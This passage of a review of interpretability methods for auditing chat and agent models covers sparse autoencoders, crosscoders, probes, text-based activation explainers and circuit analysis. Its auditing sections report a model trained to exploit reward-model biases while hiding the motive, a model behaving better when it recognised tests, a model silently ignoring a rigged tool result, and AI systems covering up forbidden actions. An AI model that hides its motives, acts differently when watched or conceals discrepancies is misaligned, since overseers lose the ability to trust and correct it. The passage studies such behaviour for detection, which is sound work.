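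On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so training does not push weak directions toward zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because the pair would use two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder marked fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed.

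Many of the surviving features concern the user's request or the model's role in the conversation. One is active when a user states something false, and another is active on questions about the model's own feelings and experiences. Several respond to different grounds for refusal, such as requests for dangerous instructions or a user's remarks about a nationality. Others relate to jokes, summaries, missing information or the requested length of an answer. Someone auditing a chat model would want features for concepts like these, since a misread request or a missed false premise is a plausible cause of failure.

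About 40% of the chat-only features are also active mainly on chat template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by running the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the real chat model's as those they got by adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features to the base model's activations at every position. An audit that skips template tokens would therefore miss much of what distinguishes a chat model from its base model.

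In the same kind of experiment, adding all of the crosscoder's features to the base activations closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the second to tenth tokens of a response, but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. The features therefore account for the start of a response better than for the rest, which is a bad sign for using them to study agents, whose outputs are long.

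Minder and colleagues also say that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on new text. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength, which both models share. If chat training makes an existing direction active on new text, the direction is active there only in the chat model, and the crosscoder may record it as chat-only. Their results are therefore compatible with feature drift. The distinction may not matter much for finding the causes of failures, as long as the feature is in the dictionary and its label fits the chat model.

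### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, avoids most of the doubts about reuse by including a chat version of every dictionary. Each layer of every Gemma 3 model has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, in two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and at two levels of sparsity. For the 62 layers of the 27B chat model, that makes 744 SAEs. Four layers of each model have more SAEs to choose from, with up to a million features.

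McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by training the base model's SAEs further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma model being studied wrote the replies, so each dictionary is trained on text from its own model rather than from another one. Starting from the base SAEs makes training faster and more stable and allows a direct comparison of the two versions. But a dictionary that starts with the base model's concepts might be less likely to find ones that only the chat model has.

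Several design choices matter for an audit. The SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's strength to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above, so strong features do not shrink. Matryoshka training is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. If a feature for error messages were inactive whenever a feature for Python errors was active, an auditor could wrongly conclude that error messages had nothing to do with failure. McDougall and colleagues also penalised features that were active very often, and eliminated all that were active on more than 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but representing a state that lasts through a whole conversation, such as pretending to be a certain character, might require one.

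The published evaluations mostly use text like Gemma's pretraining data, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and exclude the start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence markers. This is reasonable for comparing SAE designs, but it is weak evidence of how well the chat dictionaries work on conversations, especially on template tokens. For most purposes, Google recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with 64,000 or 256,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active per token. These would also be a sensible default for an audit, once the auditor has checked how well they fit the auditor's own transcripts.

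The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, which are much more expensive. Suppose that a model has $L$ layers, with $F$ features per layer and activations of size $d$. A separate SAE for each layer needs an encoder and a decoder with $Fd$ weights each, so the total is $2LFd$. In a multi-layer dictionary, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer and every later one, and needs a separate direction for each. Features in the first layer have $L$ directions, those in the second $L-1$, and so on down to 1. The total is

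$$\underbrace{LFd}_{\text{encoders}} + \underbrace{\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,Fd}_{\text{decoders}}$$

The decoder term grows with the square of the number of layers. Going from the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B to the 62 layers of the 27B model multiplies it by 5.6, while the equivalent term for separate SAEs grows by a factor of 2.4, before accounting for the larger $d$. McDougall and colleagues spread the weights over many devices, skipped computations for inactive features and started from trained single-layer SAEs. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders, which are used to trace circuits, only for the 270M and 1B models. The larger models have crosscoders that cover four layers.

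McDougall and colleagues report that the whole project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives the total computation used. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team no longer prioritizes fundamental research on SAEs, so a successor on this scale is far from certain.

An audit of one layer takes far fewer resources, even for a very large model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese reasoning model. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year of GPU time, but software built to serve models to many users processes tens of thousands of tokens per second, which reduces the time to days.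 For smaller models, Goodfire considers tens of millions of tokens enough for a useful SAE.

### Keeping conversations intact

Block training, the usual procedure, joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of, for example, 2,048 tokens. When the documents are conversations, a piece may contain the end of one and the start of another. Attention can then carry information from a conversation about tax law into the model's processing of an unrelated question about cooking. Chat models normally don't see such mixtures.

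Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple alternative called FAST in *Breaking the Block*, presented at ICML in 2026. FAST puts each conversation into the model's chat template, runs it separately, and shuffles activations from different conversations together only after the model has computed them. The researchers compared FAST with block training on general text and with block training on the same conversations, using seven Llama and Qwen chat models.

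The most striking result in the FAST paper's abstract is the squared error on special tokens, which include the template markers, in Qwen2.5-7B. The base-2 logarithm of this error was 0.65 for FAST and 5.20 for block training on general text, a reduction in error by a factor of about 23. Most of that improvement came from using conversations, since block training on conversations gave 1.51, and FAST reduced the error from there by a factor of only 1.8. Over all tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, FAST's error was about 17% lower than that of block training on general text and 2% lower than that of block training on conversations.

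The benefit of separating conversations was larger in Llama 3.1 8B with a JumpReLU SAE. When Li and colleagues limited FAST to the same 2,048 tokens as block training, its error was still about six times lower on special tokens and a third lower overall, so longer inputs do not explain the advantage. The size of the advantage varies a lot between models and SAE designs, but FAST is easy to adopt and there is little reason not to use it.

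FAST also made more features readable. GPT-4o rated each feature from 1 to 5 for how clear a pattern there was in the five texts that activated it most. In Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of FAST's features scored 4 or 5, compared with 10.2% after training on conversations in blocks and 7.0% after training on general text. Nearly four out of five of FAST's features still had no clear meaning. One reason may be that its SAEs were trained on only 41 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what Galichin and colleagues used for their base SAEs. With such a dictionary, many features that pass an audit's statistical test would probably be hard to explain.

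### Borrowing from a smaller model

It is also possible to start from the dictionary of a smaller model in the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, trained two simple maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model. Each map is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset. $T_\downarrow$ takes the large model's activations to the small model's space, and $T_\uparrow$ takes them back. Putting the small model's SAE between the two gives an SAE for the large model:

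$$\mathrm{SAE}_{\text{large}}(h) = T_\uparrow\big(\mathrm{SAE}_{\text{small}}(T_\downarrow(h))\big)$$

The maps are simple enough to merge with the SAE's own weights, leaving an ordinary SAE of the right size. The transferred SAE does not work well as it is. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, such a transfer left up to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because the transferred features can only use as many dimensions of the large model's space as the small model has.

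The transferred SAE was still useful as a starting point for further training. For two small Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters), it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation for the maps. This estimate assumes that the activations are already stored. Producing them takes much of the computation for a large model, so the overall saving would be smaller. Chen and colleagues also paired models of the same kind and did not use their maps to go from a base model to its chat version. If a chat model's base version has a dictionary, fine-tuning that dictionary seems more promising, since doing so for Mistral took less than 1% of the original tokens.

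### Newer models and what their dictionaries have read

Several groups released or announced dictionaries for newer open models in 2026, but fewer than one might expect are for chat models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models from Alibaba, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Only the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from an instruction-tuned model, and even those were trained on general text. The team also filtered out extremely large activations, so the dictionaries may fit poorly on the tokens that caused trouble in Mistral.

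*Qwen-Scope* includes a small example of using features to diagnose a failure. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking features by how strongly they activated on that response identified one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese, whereas suppressing the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small did not change that model's behaviour. But a feature for Chinese text was bound to be active on a response containing Chinese, so suppressing it does not necessarily show why the model switched languages.

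He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B and the first nine layers of Qwen3 8B. They trained the dictionaries on educational web pages and evaluated them on more pages of the same kind, so the activations come from chat models but the text contains no chats. This is a real limitation, given how much the text mattered in Galichin and colleagues' experiments.

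| Dictionaries | Chat models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, all layers | General text, then the model's replies to chat prompts |
| Li and colleagues | Seven Llama and Qwen models, selected layers | Conversations, each run separately |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B, all layers | General text |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, nine layers | Educational web pages |

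Neuronpedia lists others, including SAEs for the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 families and for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Size alone no longer prevents an audit, because dictionaries also exist for much larger models. Goodfire has released one for Llama 3.3 70B, building on earlier work with the LMSYS conversations, and its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

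None of the suites in the table was trained on agent trajectories. Their training conversations come from people talking to chatbots or from instruction datasets. One dataset that Li and colleagues used, with "agentinstruct" in its name, contains instructions and answers that agents helped to generate, not records of agents at work. The conversations are also short. In FAST's training data, 96.6% have at most 2,048 tokens. An agent's context often contains tens of thousands of tokens of tool calls, file listings, error messages and web pages. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) comes closest, with a crosscoder for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use tools with reinforcement learning.

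It is unclear how much this gap matters. Code and web pages are common in general training text, so the dictionary may already have many of the necessary features. But if moving from general text to conversations hurts a dictionary's fit more than moving from a base model to a chat model, then moving from conversations to trajectories could hurt it too. An auditor can check by measuring the explained variance on their own trajectories, separately for the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool outputs and the template tokens. If the fit is poor, further training is practical. Training on five million tokens repaired Mistral's dictionary, and 500 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each would supply that many.

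## Features compared with probes and text explanations

A dictionary may not be worth using even if it fits a chat model well. In the audit of GPT-2 small, a probe on the raw activations predicted failure as well as the top hundred features did. Whether features are worth using on a larger model depends on the auditor's goal, which might be to predict a known label (such as whether a run will fail), to change what the model does, or to discover a cause that nobody has thought of.

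### Predicting a known label

Researchers had good reason to expect features to help with prediction. A probe on raw activations has one weight for each of several thousand dimensions, so it can easily pick up accidental correlations in a small training set. A probe limited to a few features, each standing for one concept, is less able to do so. It should therefore predict better when labels are scarce or noisy, or when the test data differ from the training data.

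Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected more than a hundred yes-or-no classification datasets and made the task difficult in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score from a toolbox, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the toolbox improved the final result. This is a fair test because it copies the choice a practitioner faces. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. The researchers also found apparent strengths of SAEs, such as exposing badly labelled data, but got similar results with simpler methods.

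Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on detecting harmful requests, a task closer to a chat audit. A probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they worked on similar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also generalised worse than one on the original activation, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

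In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had expected sparse probes to generalise better, but this proved mostly false. The raw probe is the obvious choice for an auditor who has labelled runs and only wants to flag failures, though it does not show why the runs fail.

### Changing behaviour

The best-known example of steering in a safety test did not use a dictionary. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.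 SAEs have also done poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

Steering with features can still work well in some cases. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment on how harmful subject matter affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Removing the "keys" feature from GPT-2 small produced no comparable improvement. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates as preliminary. A steering vector made without a feature dictionary might also have worked.

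### Supposed reasoning features

Discovery is harder to score because there is no label to compare with. Researchers often look for features of reasoning by comparing a model's written-out reasoning with ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. But the two also differ in vocabulary. Written-out reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to "wait" will separate them very well.

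Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself favours such features. They model the activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between different ways of reasoning, and is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions with an average squared length of 1. They give the SAE a perfect set of directions, so that the sparsity penalty is the only source of error. As in the crosscoder example, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ takes $\lambda/2$ off each coordinate and removes any that are smaller, so the cue loses only $\lambda/2$. For the rest, the average squared length that survives is at most

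$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.2b$. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, then $u = 1$ and at most 48% of its squared length survives. With 400 directions the limit is about 5%, and with 900 it is 0.3%, because each direction then carries so little of the variation that the penalty removes nearly all of it. Ma and colleagues say that they use the model to motivate their experiments, not to describe how a real SAE trains. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features.

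Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took each feature's highest activation in each text, ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ and kept the top 100. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the same statistic to compare failures with successes, so the results are directly relevant to feature audits.

For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They put three words at the start, scattered them, substituted them for other words, or added the context that usually comes before them. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates became active after the insertion.

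A language model then looked for counterexamples to the remaining candidates. For each feature, it wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased the most activating passages of reasoning to lower the activation while keeping the meaning. This ruled out every remaining candidate. Steering with a few of the features also barely changed benchmark results.

Ma and colleagues used a strict test. They judged each candidate by the insertion with the strongest effect, which makes it easier to class a feature as driven by words. Someone who searched hard enough could probably find an exception to almost any feature, including useful ones. The results show that a large $d$ and a plausible label are weak evidence for an abstract interpretation. They don't show that the models have no internal representation of reasoning, since it may be spread over many features or missing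 from the dictionary. An auditor who finds a feature for "careless planning" in failed runs could insert the words that most strongly activate it into successful runs before believing the label.

### What nobody thought to label

Defenders of SAEs can accept all of this and reply that a probe only detects what it was trained to detect, while an SAE's dictionary also contains features nobody was looking for. For example, researchers found the chat-only features of Gemma 2 2B, including one for false statements by the user, without labelling examples of them. Nanda and colleagues, despite their disappointment with SAE probes, still consider SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things. SAEs can also help researchers study models whose activations they can't access. Jiang and colleagues fed the replies of several chat models to an open model, examined its SAE features and found that Grok 4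 was unusually cautious.

An auditing game is a tougher test of discovery. Researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive by training it further on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. The biases range from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a dangerous reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An auditor wins by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

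In earlier work on this game, AI agents acting as auditors could win with the help of an SAE. This is probably the best evidence that features can reveal a cause nobody specified in advance. But that SAE's training data included the synthetic documents, and the agents failed when they used an SAE trained without those documents. An SAE can only reveal an unexpected concept if the concept appeared often enough in its training data, and an auditor studying a new model with an unknown fault cannot be sure that it did.

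### Turning an activation into text

A language model can describe an activation in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to train a model to do this without giving it the correct descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall structure as an SAE, but with a short text in place of the list of feature strengths.

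The process begins with one activation $h$ from the target model, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, which the researchers rescale to length 1. An activation verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the vector itself replaces the usual token embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. An activation reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one where $h$ came from, reads only this text. A simple linear map with an offset turns its final activation into a guess at the original vector. Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

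$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\,\cdot \mid h)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and $h$ as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs sampled words, and gradients of the error can't pass back through the sampling to its weights. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. Both models learn on every batch.

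This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Two copies of a capable model could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably need to represent where each one ends. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During this stage, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the language normal.

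### How well the explanations do

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on classification, so it had already reached most of its final accuracy after the warm-up. A language model with access to the full prompt would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks measure whether NLAs improve with training and were not meant to show that an NLA beats reading the transcript.

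The researchers checked whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning. The explanations were also generally consistent with the SAE features active on the same token. However, the quality of their writing declined during training, and the rate of false statements about the prompt stayed substantial and roughly constant.

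A more demanding check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors to steer the model at the line break. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some results were odd.

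This could have worked only because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. A system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit did not mention any number. The original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

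### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs were most useful for suggesting where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned others. In the Russian transcript, the word "Russian" appeared in explanations before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The model seemed to be checking for signs of the user's "real" native language. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language. The investigation therefore identified the cause of the problem, whereas the Chinese-text feature in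 Qwen3 identified only the symptom.

Another case involves tool use, so it is especially relevant to agents. The model had to work out a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. Words about deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that it registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had calculated 491 early and relied on it. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original question and outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's output.

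The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not express. For each transcript, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the response. A grader marked the transcript if any explanation described the situation as a test. It marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It also marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

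These comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false alarm on one explanation in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. Some explanations also count as aware because they name a benchmark, but a model could recognise the format of a benchmark question without concluding that anyone is testing it. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it was being tested. Even tokens right next to such a statement had explanations that did not mention a test.

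In the auditing game, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not reliably help; they revealed individual biases, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers made the NLA from copies of the audited model, whose weights had already absorbed the fictional Oxford study. Neither tool's own training included the study, but the NLA's explanations might partly reflect those inherited weights rather than the activation. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models, which suggests that the activation does matter. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy of it, so the advantage is legitimate in practice, even if it makes the explanations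 harder to trust as readings of an activation.

The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the biases. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, they found the study almost immediately, and the NLA provided no additional benefit.

### Fluent but false

An explanation can contain false statements that a reader can check against the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA produced an explanation that referred to a specific chronicle the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable statements from many explanations and compare them with the prompts. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and false statements were usually still related to the subject. A statement that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more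 likely to be true. Deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

All of these checks concern the prompt, which an auditor can compare with the explanation. Auditors care about statements of what the model believes or intends, and nobody can check those in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Nobody can tell which part of the activation produced a given sentence, either. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, singles out this combination because a monitor is of little use if it can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. An SAE or a linear probe is too simple to invent an explanation, although a person reading its output still can. The model may also be unable to put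 some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

Asking questions directly does not solve the problem. Activation oracles are language models that answer a researcher's question about an activation, and the researchers trained some from their verbalizers. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. The question also gives the oracle material for a false answer. An NLA receives no such hint, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian.

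The compute that NLAs require limits their use to short stretches of text. Reinforcement learning for an NLA of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. An SAE or a probe could run on the whole transcript. A sensible approach would be to use NLAs on a few tokens to suggest causes, then use tools that need less compute to check those causes across all runs.

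### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues cite their experience with SAEs as one reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but in hindsight the team did not know how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. They learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

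Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a task whose solution would be real evidence of progress towards safer AI. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex tools only when those fail. By that rule, a feature audit should have to outperform a probe and a careful reading of the transcripts. They think that partial understanding has already proved useful, but that near-complete understanding is still far away. They do not say that reverse-engineering is useless or that others should stop.

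Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, but put more weight on urgency. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

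Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda has come to think that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. The auditing results give this some support, because the NLA's text about the rigged tool could have been made up and needed an attribution graph to back it up.

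Others object to the new way of measuring progress. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argues that people who make major discoveries can rarely say in advance how they will be used, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that comparing methods with simple baselines favors those that improve a score, whether or not they produce any understanding. That worry is fair for research as a whole but less convincing for someone who has to explain a particular failure. If a probe or a search for the word "keys" does as well, they have little reason to believe the more complicated explanation.

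A few researchers reject how the dispute is framed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are readable enough to make a separate dictionary unnecessary. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each miss something, and presents predictive concept decoders as an alternative. These decoders pass an activation through a short list of learned concepts before a language model answers questions about it, so each answer has to rest on concepts a person can inspect. If this works well, features would still be useful for checking fluent text explanations, and they may be better suited to that than to competing with probes.

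## Circuit analysis in larger and tuned models

Features, probes and text explanations describe what a model's activations contain, while circuit analysis aims to explain how the model got from its input to its answer. Until 2022 most researchers studied particular neurons or features, as Yao and Prakash (2024) recount in *Circuit Discovery*. The IOI study was one of the first to trace a whole computation in a language model, and it took a lot of manual work. Doing the same for a chat model requires a search that takes much less work, and probably a better unit of analysis than the attention head.

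### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking first for the heads that affect it directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. Their method, path patching, tests one connection at a time. They ran GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The other heads kept their original outputs, so any change in the logit difference came from that connection.

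Most of the 144 heads hardly mattered. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop, and patching either of two others caused a large rise. The first three, called name mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name mover heads, that name was among the five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two heads with the opposite effect lower the score of the name they attend to.

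A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Wang and colleagues therefore patched only the connections into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out because patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". These are the S-inhibition heads, which depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

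All of this relied on minimal pairs. The replacement sentence came from the same template, so patching removed the information about which name was repeated but left the grammar intact. Wang and colleagues used more specialised pairs to determine what the early heads pass on. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. The early heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it was. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned this from ordinary text, where two sentences usually differ in many ways at once.

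Even in this small model, the explanation has gaps. With everything outside the circuit set to its average output, the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the full model might also contain a second mechanism that does the same job. A stricter test removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares the average logit differences $F$:

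$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

If the circuit is complete, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. They also did not explain the MLP layers. The model can still do the task when almost any one of these layers is removed, but it fails when all the layers after the first are removed together.

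The circuit did predict a weakness. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the milk. The wrong name then scored higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. Still, an auditor of agents would want results like this, which use a mechanism to find inputs that cause failure.

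### The price of an automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component can read another's output. It begins with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a contrasting prompt and checks how much the model's predictions change. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph and $H'$ is $H$ without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

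$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probability distributions are, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On IOI, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's score unless the threshold was very small, and the results depended heavily on the choice of metric.

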